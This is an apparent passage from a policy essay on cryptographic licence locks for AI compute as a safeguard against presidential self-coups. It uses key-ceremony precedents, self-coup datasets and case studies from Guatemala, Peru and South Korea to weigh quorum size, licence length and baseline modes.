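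An officer holds a metal key to a safe deposit box, whose contents, the credentials, never leave the site. Opening the box also takes a second key, which the operator's staff hold, according to a message in DNS-OARC's *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*. So the officers can witness everything, but whoever controls the building also controls the boxes.

ICANN had planned a ceremony in Virginia for 23 April 2020, but the pandemic kept most of the officers from travelling. Without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July. ICANN considered bringing in officers from around the world anyway, using only American officers on another date, or holding the ceremony with staff alone. When it also raised the idea of using officers' credentials in their absence, Myasoedov (2020) warned on a mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

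ICANN held the ceremony in California, closer to its headquarters. The officers for that site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, and four of them posted their keys to different members of staff, according to Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*. The staff opened the boxes on their behalf. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that seven people would be in the room while the officers watched remotely, and that the ceremony would produce nine months of signatures instead of three. Managers had changed the formal rules on 6 April to permit this, according to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*.

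It worked, and the root zone stayed signed. But a lock on AI compute could not safely copy the arrangement, because a president could detain the keyholders and then invoke the emergency rules written for their absence. Those four officers cooperated, but the current rules also let staff act without them. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers cannot come and there is no time to wait, staff may drill open the boxes while filming themselves. If neither site is usable, staff may generate a temporary key elsewhere without the keyholders and publish it for the world's computers to trust.

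This is sensible for the internet, because an outage would hurt everybody and ICANN has little to gain from misusing the key, but a government could exploit every such exception to a lock meant to restrain it. A nine-month stock of signatures would also be dangerous, because a president planning a self-coup could cite an epidemic, a storm or a strike to ask the holders for extra permission in advance. The chips would therefore need a firm limit on how much permission they could store.

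### The cryptographers' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research had the opposite problem in 2025, a rule with no exceptions. It held an online election for three directors and four officers, with voting from 17 October to 16 November. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's explanation that all three had to take part so that no two could collude to fix the result or read individual votes.

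One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part of the key, so nobody could ever count the votes. The association cancelled the election and set a new vote for 21 November to 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee, and the association lowered the quorum from all three trustees to two and promised clearer written instructions, according to Turner (2025) in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*.

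If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a key, lowering the quorum from three out of three to two out of three cuts the chance that the trustees cannot act from about 14% to about 0.7%. But any two trustees can then collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. A reader commenting on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) suggested three out of five. Two colluding trustees would then be one short, the others could still act if two lost their keys, and the chance of failure would be about 0.1%.

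Ordinary citizens would probably lose keys more often than professional cryptographers, and might not notice for years. IANA has a simple way to check for this with the root key. Its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* advises recovery holders to keep their smart cards in a bank, and explains that they typically send in a yearly photograph of the card with a secret phrase that IANA supplies. If more than one share goes missing, IANA starts planning to split the key again. Citizens with compute keys could sign a harmless test message every few months, so that the others could replace missing shares while a quorum still existed.

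No state tried to force anyone to sign in either case, and nobody had to choose between handing over a key and going to prison. The root key officers had to deal with closed borders, and the association with a mistake. All of the people involved had professional reputations to protect. The cases are good evidence about lost keys, travel and procedure, but they provide very little evidence about whether a schoolteacher would hold out against the police.

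### Would citizens refuse?

Citizens who hold keys may not want to refuse a president who stages a self-coup. Most Peruvians approved of Fujimori's, and many Tunisians celebrated Saied's. Both presidents attacked legislatures that many voters despised. In Seoul, the crowd sided with the legislators when President Yoon declared martial law in 2024.

This evidence doesn't measure exactly what citizen keyholders would have done. Fujimori's censors kept criticism out of the newspapers, so some Peruvians who told pollsters they approved of his self-coup may have known little about it or been afraid to object. The people in the Seoul crowd chose to face soldiers at midnight, so they were not a random sample of South Koreans. A group of keyholders picked by lot would be much closer to a random sample, which would make its behaviour easier to predict.

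Suppose a lottery gives keys to 1,000 people, and each signs a renewal only if they support the president. The range in the table covers about 95% of possible draws.

| Public support for the president | Signatures the president would get | Quorum of 501 | Quorum of 751 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 370 to 430 | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| 60% | 570 to 630 | Chips run | Chips stop |
| 80% | 775 to 825 | Chips run | Chips run |

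Drawing more citizens at random reduces the chance variation in the share of keyholders who support a self-coup, but it doesn't change the expected share. A large random group will closely match public opinion, including any support for a self-coup. If a bare majority of keyholders could unlock the compute, the lock would protect against an unpopular president, but a popular one could get both access and the public's formal approval.

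A quorum of 751 out of 1,000 keyholders would stop a president with 60% support, but it would also let any 250 holders shut down the chips in ordinary times by refusing to sign. More than a quarter of the country opposes almost every elected president. Many opponents would still sign, because they would not want to shut down hospitals' computers over a dispute such as a tax bill, but an organised opposition might persuade enough of them to refuse.

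Frequent renewals may help because keyholders can change their answer as a president loses support. A weekly renewal would have asked Tunisian keyholders about 35 times between July 2021, when Saied suspended parliament, and the next March, when its members voted against him. His support weakened over those months. Keyholders would probably have said yes in July and might have said no by the winter, though some would have been afraid to by then. Volunteers would be less likely to follow the public mood, because a panel could pick people with a record of defending the constitution. But if a few dozen volunteers blocked a popular president, he could tell the country that an unelected group had taken control of its computers.

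### Threats, secrecy and bribes

Police would struggle to arrest 5,000 keyholders in a night, but the government could make it a crime to withhold a renewal, arrest 20 holders on television and wait for the others to worry about their jobs and children. Each holder would know that one signature among thousands hardly matters, which makes it easier to give in. Legislators at least have colleagues around them and could gain or lose a reputation for courage.

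Secrecy would protect holders from this, but IANA makes its representatives' names public so that the internet community can judge whether they are independent. If the names of AI keyholders were secret, outsiders could not rule out that half were officials with false identities. One compromise is to publish the method of the draw and the number of holders, and let auditors from several parties and countries interview a small random sample. The auditors would learn some names, so the sample should be too small to affect the quorum.

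Some threshold schemes produce a signature that proves enough keyholders took part without revealing which ones. The computer that combines their contributions could still record who they were, so keyholders would need several such computers, some abroad, and a way to reach them anonymously.

Hiding signatures from the police also makes them easier to sell in private. A secret ballot discourages vote-buying because voters cannot prove how they voted, but a buyer can test a signature share before paying. At $10,000 each, 5,001 signatures would cost about $50 million, a twentieth of the budget of the secret project Petrie worries about. Under a revocation lock, the president would be paying holders not to sign the stop order. A holder could take the money and sign anyway, so a careful buyer would ask for the holder's signing device.

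Replacing the citizen keyholders every year would limit the damage from bribes and threats, because a president would have to start again with each new group. But anyone drawn after the self-coup would come from a register the president controlled, so the chips should keep accepting keys from the last group that took over while the legislature was still free to meet. That group would need to stay willing to serve for as long as the crisis lasted.

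### Finding out in time

South Korea's martial law in 2024 began after 10 p.m. on 3 December and was over by 5 a.m. the next day. To stop the chips that night, thousands of citizen keyholders would have had to wake up, understand what was happening and sign a stop order before it ended.

Each device could sound an alarm when, say, two of six bodies sent a signed warning. The six might include the speaker of the legislature, the highest court, two broadcasters and two foreign embassies. A low quorum would be reasonable because the alarm would only prompt citizens to decide, but people would learn to ignore it after repeated false alarms. The warning should arrive by satellite or foreign radio as well as by phone, because the executive can shut down the phone network. Citizens would still need a way to send their signatures back out.

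Holders would then have to judge what the warning meant. Few people could work out, at home late at night, whether a president's emergency measures were constitutional. The device should display a question they can answer from the news or by asking someone in the capital, such as whether soldiers are keeping legislators out of their building. Even then, a holder who thought the legislators deserved it could answer truthfully and still let the chips run.

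## Whether keys matter when soldiers obey the executive

Legislators, governors, foreign officials and citizens could all refuse to sign for a president who stages a self-coup, but none of them could make a soldier leave a data center. Many scholars of coups would therefore doubt that who holds the keys matters much. They think a self-coup succeeds if the armed forces, officials and enough of the public go along with it, whatever formal powers others hold.

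*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) argues that a president needs accomplices to stage a self-coup, because nobody has a legal duty to carry out an unlawful order, whereas generals can bring down a government alone. Party leaders, judges, police and civilian groups can all help, but the armed forces matter most. The article compares nine attempts in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Leaders in Pakistan, Uruguay and Peru had the army's backing and closed the legislature. Leaders in Indonesia, Ecuador and Gambia declared emergencies that the army would not enforce, and all three lost office. Only El Salvador's president had the army's backing and still failed.

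Other political scientists have argued that presidents stage self-coups because they fear punishment, such as a court ruling against them or impeachment by the legislature. Pion-Berlin and colleagues reply that a president with military support can ignore both the court and the legislature. Researchers at GIGA, a German institute for area studies, report that scholars agree a self-coup needs at least the tacit support of the security forces.

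If soldiers obey the president, they can arrest the keyholders and guard the data center while engineers try to bypass the locks on the chips. If soldiers refuse, the self-coup collapses and the locks aren't needed. A sceptic can add that Fujimori closed Peru's Congress with tanks and a television broadcast, so locking the country's computers would probably have done little to slow him.

The dilemma leaves out undecided soldiers. Officers may wait to see which side will win, as in the military coups that Naunihal Singh describes, and a court ruling, a vote or a signed order might influence them while they wait. The comparison of nine countries can't settle whether this happens, because it records only whether each army supported the president. An army that abandoned the president after a court ruling is classified the same way as one that refused from the start.

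### How often self-coups succeed

The most widely repeated count is 148 attempted self-coups between 1946 and early 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. The blog Sharpen Your Axe claims that only 12 of the 148 (8.1%) succeeded and concludes that institutions are usually too strong for the plotters. If that were true, locks would be largely unnecessary.

Academic datasets give a very different picture. The four-in-five success rate mentioned earlier is John Chin's. He and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that their database held 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu's 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, counts 83 "autocoups" from 1945 to 2023, of which 64 succeeded. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found 31 self-coups and give results for 30 of them, leaving out monarchies. Leaders succeeded in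 18 of 21 attempts under dictatorships, two of seven in presidential democracies and two of two in parliamentary democracies.

| Source | What it counts | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen Your Axe | Self-coups since 1946, undefined | 148 | 12 (8%) |
| Asia Times | Self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945 | 46 | More than 80% |
| Zhu | Leaders who extend their terms by unconstitutional means | 83 | 64 (77%) |
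| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Leaders who use coercion against another branch | 30 | 22 (73%) |

The figure of 12 successes is almost certainly wrong, since even the smallest academic total that gives a number of successes includes 22. The blog took its numbers from an online encyclopedia, which it says also lists 21 successful self-coups, some from before 1946, such as Napoleon III's in 1851. A list like that contains well-known examples, while the 148 is an estimate of every attempt. Somebody may have arrived at 12 by counting the listed examples since 1946, then divided that by the 148, which would make success look much rarer than it is. The blog does not show how anyone arrived at the figure.

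The academic datasets also differ, mainly because they define self-coups differently. Zhu's definition concerns the leader's term in office, so it includes a president who evades a term limit but leaves the legislature open. Just over half of Chin and Wright's cases were attacks on the courts or the legislature, and about 40% were attempts to undermine elections or keep the winners out of office. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight international datasets with his own research and verified 147 self-coups from 1950 to 2022. He found that researchers disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened. A broader dataset, described in *Incumbent takeovers*, includes gradual seizures of power and lists 495 events from 1918 to 2019.

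The most relevant cases for a lock on AI compute are open attacks on another branch of government in a democracy. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count nine, of which four succeeded. That is a much lower rate than four in five, but with only nine cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in seven to nearly four in five. Reclassifying a single case would also change the result noticeably. For example, the 2020 attempt by El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, counts as a failure because he backed down, but some lists include a successful self-coup by him in 2021.

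A deeper problem with success rates is that leaders choose when to try. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a working paper on ordinary coups, argues that plotters act mainly when they expect to win, and the same is probably true of presidents. A safeguard that deters weaker plotters could therefore raise the success rate of the remaining attempts. Suppose that without locks, 100 presidents would attempt self-coups and 70 would succeed. If locks deter 40 of them, including 20 who would have won, then 50 of the remaining 60 succeed. The success rate rises from 70% to 83% even though the locks have prevented 20 self-coups.

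Researchers rarely learn about coups that were considered but never attempted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events of all kinds since 1945, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, but these are only the plots that somebody discovered. The list would not include a president who thought about a self-coup and decided that the courts were too strong.

Zhu's thesis also compares the aftermath of ordinary coups and self-coups, using a standard score of how democratic a country's institutions are. After an ordinary coup, the score typically falls sharply and recovers within two years. After a self-coup, it falls and is still lower two years later. Keyholders may therefore have to hold out for years, unless their refusal helps to end the self-coup early.

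### What kinds of resistance work

*Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding*, by Friesen and Riedl, studies resistance more closely than the coup datasets do. Their Democratic Attacks and Resistance Events (DARE) dataset covers 1,170 attacks on democracy under elected leaders in 14 countries. For each attack, coders recorded who started it, what it targeted and whether it used the law or abused power. They scored its scope and magnitude from one to five. The murder of a journalist, for example, gets the lowest score for scope and the highest for magnitude. They then scored the resistance of nine groups from zero to five and recorded whether the attack went ahead fully, partly or not at all.

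About two-thirds of the attacks targeted media, civil society, civil liberties and opposition parties. Only 4.4% targeted legislatures and 8.9% courts, but attacks on institutions tended to be more severe. Governments carried out 70.6% of all the attacks in full and 18.1% in part, and 11.2% failed or led to full accountability.

Friesen and Riedl estimated how strongly each group's resistance was associated with blocking an attack. They used a scale from zero, for an attack that went ahead fully, to one, for an attack that was fully blocked. Going from no resistance to maximum resistance by judges was associated with a rise of 0.52. The figure was 0.32 for the bureaucracy, 0.28 for the legislature, 0.17 for domestic civil society and 0.09 for citizens' protests. In the 114 most severe attacks, only resistance by judges and the bureaucracy had a statistically significant association with blocking.

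These results seem to contradict the sceptics, since judges don't command soldiers. But Friesen and Riedl count soldiers who refuse orders as part of the bureaucracy, so their data can't separate refusals by the army from refusals by ministries. Judges may also resist more often when they expect others to obey them. If so, part of the courts' apparent strength comes from the officials and officers who would carry out their rulings.

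Courts and officials resisted much more often when the leader's party lacked a majority in the legislature. Judges resisted 27% of attacks when the ruling party had no majority, 14% when it had one, and 5% when it had two-thirds of the seats. Their resistance was also less effective against a dominant party. Presidents who stage self-coups often face a hostile legislature, so they may meet the kind of judicial resistance that has worked best in other countries. A constitutional court might therefore make a good keyholder, unless the president has had years to fill it with allies.

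The evidence on mass protest is mixed. Friesen and Riedl find that protests do little to block a particular attack, although opposition movements later defeated several of these leaders in elections. Judges did not resist more when there were protests, but they did when civil society groups resisted, probably because those groups bring the lawsuits that judges need before they can rule. *Resisting democratic backsliding* (Riedl 2025) extends the project to 28 cases and argues that public pressure gives institutions courage and direction. Chin and Wright suggest that large crowds opposing a self-coup may also make soldiers nervous and lead them to defect.

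Newer data on protest may help, but they fit self-coups imperfectly. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) records episodes that lasted more than a week and had at least a thousand participants, along with any defections from the government. It therefore excludes resistance that defeats a self-coup in one night. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino et al., 2026) introduces a dataset on when security forces turn against a government, though a campaign to bring down a regime is different from one to restore a parliament.

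DARE also has little evidence on sudden self-coups. Most of its events are small steps by leaders who stayed in office for years, and its first version covers 14 countries but not Peru. Its Guatemalan cases begin in 2019, long after the country's best-known self-coup. Two failed self-coups show more closely how courts, legislatures and armies affect one another.

### Guatemala, May and June 1993

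By May 1993, President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala was under investigation for corruption and feared impeachment. Guatemalans had been protesting since March, at first over electricity and transport prices. Early on 25 May, Serrano dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court, suspended 59 articles of the constitution and imposed censorship. He told the electoral tribunal to call elections for a constituent assembly within 60 days. His plan closely resembled Fujimori's from the year before.

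Serrano misjudged his support. Business leaders, human rights groups and Maya activists, who rarely worked together, all opposed him. Journalists evaded the censors by secretly printing some copies of their newspapers on 26 May, and other people reproduced them and passed them around the country. The human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, escaped the police over the roof of his house and continued his work in hiding. The Organization of American States condemned the self-coup.

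The Constitutional Court, a separate body from the Supreme Court, ruled against Serrano, and the army eventually enforced its decisions. Serrano tried to save himself by recalling the Congress he had dissolved, but few members came. He left for El Salvador under military protection on 2 June.

His vice-president, Gustavo Espina, then proclaimed himself president, although he had supported the self-coup. Only 44 deputies turned up that evening to approve his swearing-in, and he could not take office. On 4 June the Constitutional Court ruled him ineligible because of his part in the self-coup and ordered Congress to choose a new president within 24 hours. The deputies chose de León, who had been hiding from the police eleven days earlier.

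The army's decision not to keep Serrano in power was essential, as the sceptics would expect. But the court had given the officers a lawful reason to abandon him and a lawful way to replace him. The court mattered even more after he fled. Soldiers could have accepted Espina, who was next in line and had a plausible claim, but the court and the absent deputies prevented that. If the court had also held a key to the government's computers, its order would have had about a week to influence undecided officers.

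### Peru, 7 December 2022

Thirty years after Fujimori closed Peru's Congress, President Pedro Castillo tried to do the same and failed within hours. He had won the 2021 election, but his opponents dominated Congress and were preparing their third attempt to remove him. On 7 December 2022 he announced that he was dissolving Congress, imposing a curfew and setting up an emergency government. He also called for an assembly to write a new constitution.

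Peru's constitution lets a president dissolve Congress if it has twice voted no confidence in the cabinet. Castillo claimed that two earlier disputes met this condition, but the Constitutional Court has held that only Congress can decide whether it has cast such a vote. His ministers began to resign, and the armed forces declined to support him. The court rejected the dissolution, and Congress removed Castillo and, after his arrest, swore in his vice-president, Dina Boluarte, the same day.

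All of this happened so fast that the order of events is weak evidence of who influenced whom. The officers could decide quickly because the constitution had a fairly clear rule that they could apply themselves. Public opinion was less clear, with 53% of respondents in a poll by the Institute of Peruvian Studies disagreeing with the attempt to dissolve Congress and 44% agreeing. The large protests came afterwards and supported Castillo. Boluarte's government declared a national emergency on 14 December, and security forces killed protesters in the city of Ayacucho. The armed forces had refused to help Castillo close Congress, but they were willing to use force for his lawful successor.

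The outcome of an earlier dispute depended heavily on the army's view of the law. On 30 September 2019, President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress, arguing that it had effectively denied his cabinet a vote of confidence for the second time. Congress declared him suspended and named his vice-president interim president. But the heads of the armed forces met Vizcarra and announced that they still recognised him, and crowds protested against Congress outside the legislature. Congress's vote had no effect, and the Constitutional Court ruled 106 days later that the dissolution had been lawful.

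Vizcarra's case is a problem for proposals to give legislators keys. Members of Congress sincerely thought he was acting illegally, and with a revocation lock they might have shut down the government's computers on the first night. The country's highest constitutional authority later ruled that they were wrong, though some lists still count 2019 as a successful self-coup. Requiring a court's signature as well as the legislature's would reduce the risk of a mistaken shutdown, but only if the court could rule in hours rather than months.

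### Whether institutions can move an army

In another failed self-coup, soldiers enforced a vote that the legislature had already taken. In March 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez of Ecuador tried to retire the country's entire high court. Congress voted a few weeks later to remove him, and he refused to leave. According to Pion-Berlin and colleagues, the military then withdrew its support and escorted him out of the presidential palace.

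El Salvador is harder for the sceptics to explain. In 2020 Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 heavily armed soldiers and police, and gave its members a week to approve a loan for his security plan. The army was on his side, yet he withdrew his threat after the Supreme Court ruled a few days later that he had violated the constitution. But Bukele wanted a loan and was not trying to close the legislature for good, so he had much less to lose by giving way than Fujimori did.

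In the United States, senior officers had decided where they stood long before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, which both Pion-Berlin's group and Chin and Wright treat as part of a self-coup attempt by President Trump. In June 2020 General Mark Milley, the country's top officer, walked with Trump through a square that the authorities had just cleared of protesters by force. Milley publicly apologised and became wary of any plan to use troops for political ends. In November he said in a speech that the military does not swear an oath to "a king or a queen, a tyrant or a dictator". By January he already believed that his duty was to the constitution, so no court had to persuade him.

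In these cases the army's choice was usually necessary for the self-coup to fail, but laws, court rulings and votes influenced that choice. Officers could use them to judge whether an order was lawful, and often had someone else to obey because of them. In South Korea, too, soldiers whose commanders were loyal to the president left the National Assembly after it had voted. Sceptics are right that a keyholder cannot defeat a united and determined army. Their argument is weaker where the army is divided, or where officers would prefer to stay out of politics if somebody gave them a good reason.

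A key could give officers a reason to disobey the president if they already respected the people who held it. A signed order from a constitutional court would show that the judges were free and agreed with one another, and the halted chips would make it harder to pretend nothing had happened. A key held by an obscure regulator or by volunteers might not sway officers at all. Using a key could even push undecided officers toward the president if it disabled the army's own systems.

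### If presidents need fewer people

All of these presidents depended on people who could refuse to obey. The sceptics think self-coups fail because soldiers refuse to take part. If advanced, obedient AI replaced many of these people, as Forethought warns it could, a president would no longer face most of those refusals. Keyholders who could stop the AI would then be one of the few remaining groups able to refuse, so the sceptics' own evidence would support controlling compute.

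This reply assumes, first, that governments will rely on AI for work that is essential to a self-coup. No government is known to have replaced its soldiers or officials with AI on that scale. Until that happens, a president who loses access to AI can still use police officers, paper files and tanks, which were enough for Fujimori. The lock would make ruling by decree less efficient but would probably not prevent it.

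The AI systems must also depend on chips that the keyholders control. Drones with their own processors and exempt military hardware would not. The lock must withstand attacks by the AI it is supposed to control. Petrie's design relies on attacks being slow and expensive, but a president with highly capable AI could use it to search for flaws, design new chips and track down keyholders, perhaps before the last licences ran out. AI that made soldiers unnecessary might therefore also make the lock easier to break. Developers would have to test the lock against the best available AI systems and repeat the tests as those systems improved.

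It also matters how many people have to refuse. A large army has hundreds of thousands of people, and a president has to worry that many of them might refuse. If AI replaced most of them and the lock had seven keyholders, the president would have to win over only a handful. This is an argument for larger and more varied groups of keyholders as governments automate more of their work.

Keys may be most useful while a president still needs both people and machines. Davidson's estimate that a president might need only a tenth of the force to be loyal assumes that the rest would do nothing. If the chips stopped, the president would have to ask many of those bystanders to take part, and some would refuse. The keys could therefore help without defeating the army, as long as stopping the chips left enough work for people who could still refuse.

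## Whether holders must act or can simply withhold permission

If AI compute runs only while keyholders keep renewing its licence, a keyholder in a police cell can still refuse, because refusing takes no action. A legislature that soldiers have shut out of its building also blocks the president by not renewing, so the president has to threaten or replace the holders. If compute instead runs until keyholders revoke the licence, the president only has to stop them from acting, and dissolving the legislature is enough to do that.

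Under South Korea's constitution, martial law continues until a majority of the National Assembly demands its end, as DW explains, so members must act to stop it. An Asia Times article pointed out that if a president uses martial law to ban the Assembly's activities, the Assembly cannot meet to lift it, and only the president can. Yoon's decree included such a ban. According to the Constitutional Court's verdict, translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, he told the special forces commander that the members seemed to be short of a quorum, and ordered him to break down the doors and "drag out all the people in there". He could block the vote without any member's support by keeping enough members out of the chamber. The judges said the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively.

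A constitution could instead let martial law lapse after, say, a day unless a majority voted to extend it. The opposition held 192 of the 300 seats, so Yoon would have needed at least 43 opposition votes even if everyone else had backed him. But 18 of the 190 votes against martial law came from his own party, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. Without those 18, he would have needed 61 opposition votes. Soldiers can keep legislators out of a chamber much more easily than they can make opponents vote for an extension.

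Another reason to make chips depend on renewed permission is that, as noted earlier, whoever physically holds a chip can block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues call refusing to renew a licence the only reliable remote off-switch. Engineers could try to fix a revocation lock by requiring the chips to receive a signed statement every day that no stop order exists. But the chips would then depend on whoever issues that statement, so the design would become a renewal lock with a new keyholder. A true revocation lock works only if the data center's operator passes the order on. A company might do that, at least on the first night, but an army unit guarding the building for the president would not.

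Cutting the network therefore shields the president from stop orders but also keeps licences out. One check in flexHEG, the tamper-proof enclosure described earlier, would make the loss of permission almost immediate. The chip would time the reply from a trusted server, called a landmark, and go into a restricted mode if it could not confirm that it was in an allowed place. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever runs the landmarks could disable a particular chip by not replying to it. If the landmarks were abroad, a president who cut the country off from the internet would also restrict its chips, and a damaged undersea cable would do the same even without a coup.

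Some schemes combine features of both locks. Under the voting system that Chandra and colleagues propose, an AI agent needs a minimum level of support to run, so it stops if nobody takes part. But support must also exceed opposition by a set margin, and opponents count only if they act. In the earlier example, five supporters had a combined strength of 100 and one opponent had 36. If the margin for continuing were 70, the agent would stop, because the difference is 64. If the police detained the opponent before the vote, the difference would be 100 and the agent would run. A lock meant to survive a self-coup should count only the signatures in favour, so that nobody gains by silencing opponents.

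### How long a licence should last

If key holders simply withhold permission, the chips keep running until the current licence expires. The Korea Times' *Timeline* (2025) puts Yoon's declaration of martial law at 10:30 p.m. and the vote against it at 1:02 a.m., 152 minutes later. *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024) has him speaking at 10:23 p.m. and gives the interval as 157 minutes. If a self-coup began at a random point in the week and the vote came 155 minutes later, a weekly licence would have a 1.5% chance of expiring before the vote (155 of the week's 10,080 minutes). With a daily licence, the chance would be 11%.

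The same calculation gives very different results for slower self-coups. Serrano fled Guatemala about eight days after he dissolved Congress, and Tunisia's parliament took 248 days to meet.

| Licence length | Seoul, 155 minutes | Guatemala, 8 days | Tunisia, 248 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 22% | Certain to expire | Certain to expire |
| 1 day | 11% | Certain to expire | Certain to expire |
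| 1 week | 1.5% | Certain to expire | Certain to expire |
| 30 days | 0.4% | 27% | Certain to expire |
| 90 days | 0.1% | 9% | Certain to expire |

A weekly licence would have been nearly useless in Seoul, where martial law lasted only hours, but in Guatemala it would have run out while Serrano was still in office. In Seoul, a stop order would have had an advantage over the Assembly's vote. Yoon waited until 4:27 a.m. to announce that he was lifting martial law, but chips that had received a valid order would have stopped without his agreement.

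The table overstates how well the lock works, because a president can choose when to act. A president who started the self-coup an hour after a weekly renewal would have almost seven days of computing. Staggered licences would remove this advantage. If the chips' renewal times were spread evenly through the week, about 14% of the chips would stop on each day after the last signature, whichever day the president picked. Large training runs would be disrupted at once, since they need many chips working together. Surveillance software, which can run on separate chips, would lose capacity gradually over the week.

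Petrie's licence allowance goes down with each operation rather than each hour. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of the flexHEG series that an operator could secretly leave a chip idle to save up its permission. With 100,000 chips, each holding a week's allowance, a president could run 10,000 at a time for ten weeks. A secure clock inside the chip would prevent this, because the permission would expire whether or not anybody used it.

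Petrie's design makes such hoarding harder because a chip's allowance resets to zero when it powers on. The idle chips would have to stay on for the whole ten weeks, and any chip that had to restart after a crash or repair would become permanently unusable to the hoarders. A complete loss of power would end every licence in the building, so a state utility or a few engineers could cancel a week's permission with a brief outage if they could also get past the batteries and generators. In peacetime, a data center recovering from a storm would need its keyholders' permission before it could restart.

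Short licences have two drawbacks. One is a higher risk of accidental outages. Suppose that one renewal in a thousand fails because of a network fault, a software error or a holder who misses the message, and there is no time to try again. A cluster with weekly licences would have a 5% chance of at least one outage in a year. The chance would be 31% with daily licences and 52% with two a day, the rate Petrie assumes in one of his calculations. These figures overstate the risk for longer licences, because holders can start collecting signatures days before the deadline.

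The other drawback is that every renewal gives some holder a chance to demand something in return for a signature. A legislator could ask for a road, or a foreign government for a tariff cut. With yearly renewals, these demands come once a year and everyone has time to prepare, but with daily renewals a deadline is always a few hours away. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse version, in which a party finds a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else. A president planning a self-coup could use this to cut off universities and opposition parties while the government's computers ran normally.

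Drills could replace much of this guesswork. Organisers could ask the holders, late at night and without warning, to stop a test cluster, and measure how long it takes to reach a quorum. They should repeat the drill without the phone network and with a third of the holders told not to answer. If the holders regularly needed more than 155 minutes, a revocation lock would have come too late to affect a vote like the one in Seoul. To choose a licence length, the organisers could let the test cluster's permission lapse and record which services failed, how long restarting took, and whether anyone had been quietly saving up allowance.

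### Automatic renewals, extensions and a baseline mode

Few people would sign something carefully every day for years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training runs that includes licences of this kind. It suggests approvals could be automatic under normal conditions, while the authority could refuse in high-risk cases, such as when a chip turns up in a prohibited country.

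If approval is automatic, a holder's silence again counts as consent. A server that signs every night unless the holder tells it to stop will keep signing while the holder is in prison. To prevent this, the server could require the holder's PIN every three days. With a daily licence, the chips would then run for up to four days after the holder's arrest, and the holder would have to enter the PIN only about twice a week. The police would have to capture the holder to get the PIN, and detention alone would not give it to them.

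Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies for similar problems between states. In their system, chips enforce a set of rules, and the first remedy is to make each set expire, perhaps after a month at first and later after three. A clock on the device tracks the time, and the chip locks when the rules expire. This forces owners to install new rules instead of keeping old ones that suit them. But if the approving states fail to agree on the next update, every chip locks.

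The second remedy lets some of the approvers extend the current rules without the others. The simplest version requires one signature, and a stricter version requires a majority. Extensions stop one stubborn approver from blocking everyone else, but they are dangerous in a self-coup. Suppose the president controls six of twelve keys. If any four holders could extend a licence, the president could extend it forever, however many signatures a full renewal needed. The smallest group that can keep the chips running, whether by extension or renewal, must therefore be larger than the group the president can capture.

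A limited extension would be safer. Four holders might be allowed to add three days once every ninety days, which would cover a storm or a lost device and give a president only three extra days. The chip would need to record each use. Circuits that Petrie describes could do this, since one of his alternative designs counts licences by writing to tiny one-time memory cells.

The third remedy is a baseline mode, which restricts what chips can do once their rules or licence expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights, because no authority could take it away. It might allow small clusters with slow outside connections, and particular models that the authorities had already signed as safe. Petrie and Aarne also consider a version that runs the chip more slowly. A baseline mode would make short licences much less disruptive. A hospital could keep using its scan-reading software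 through a political crisis, so a holder who refused to sign would not have to worry about harming patients.

The baseline is hard to set because, as Petrie and Aarne note, one that is too generous leaves little to govern, while one that is too strict is almost the same as having none. Nobody could reliably fix a security flaw in the baseline later, since owners could refuse the repair. A self-coup adds another difficulty, because limits on cluster size are aimed at training, which needs thousands of chips in constant contact. Searching intercepted messages for the names of protest organisers splits easily into separate jobs, so a thousand small clusters could do it almost as well as one large one. Petrie and colleagues expect that, if authorities signed the most popular models as safe, most chips meant for running finished models could operate without any licence. That would help businesses,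 but it would help a president staging a self-coup even more, because the president could run those models without the key holders' permission.

Researchers could test a proposed baseline before anyone relied on it. They would give a team a large cluster in baseline mode, some public data and a task that a usurper might want done, such as identifying the people in ten thousand photographs of a crowd. If the team could still work at half its normal speed, the baseline would allow too much computing to count as a shutdown.

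### Choosing the quorum

Somebody also has to decide how many signatures a renewal requires. Let n be the number of keys, k the quorum, c the largest number of holders that a president could capture, and a the largest number who might be absent when a lawful government needs the chips. To keep the president out, k has to be larger than c. To let the lawful government carry on, enough holders must remain to reach k. Together:

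c < k ≤ n − a

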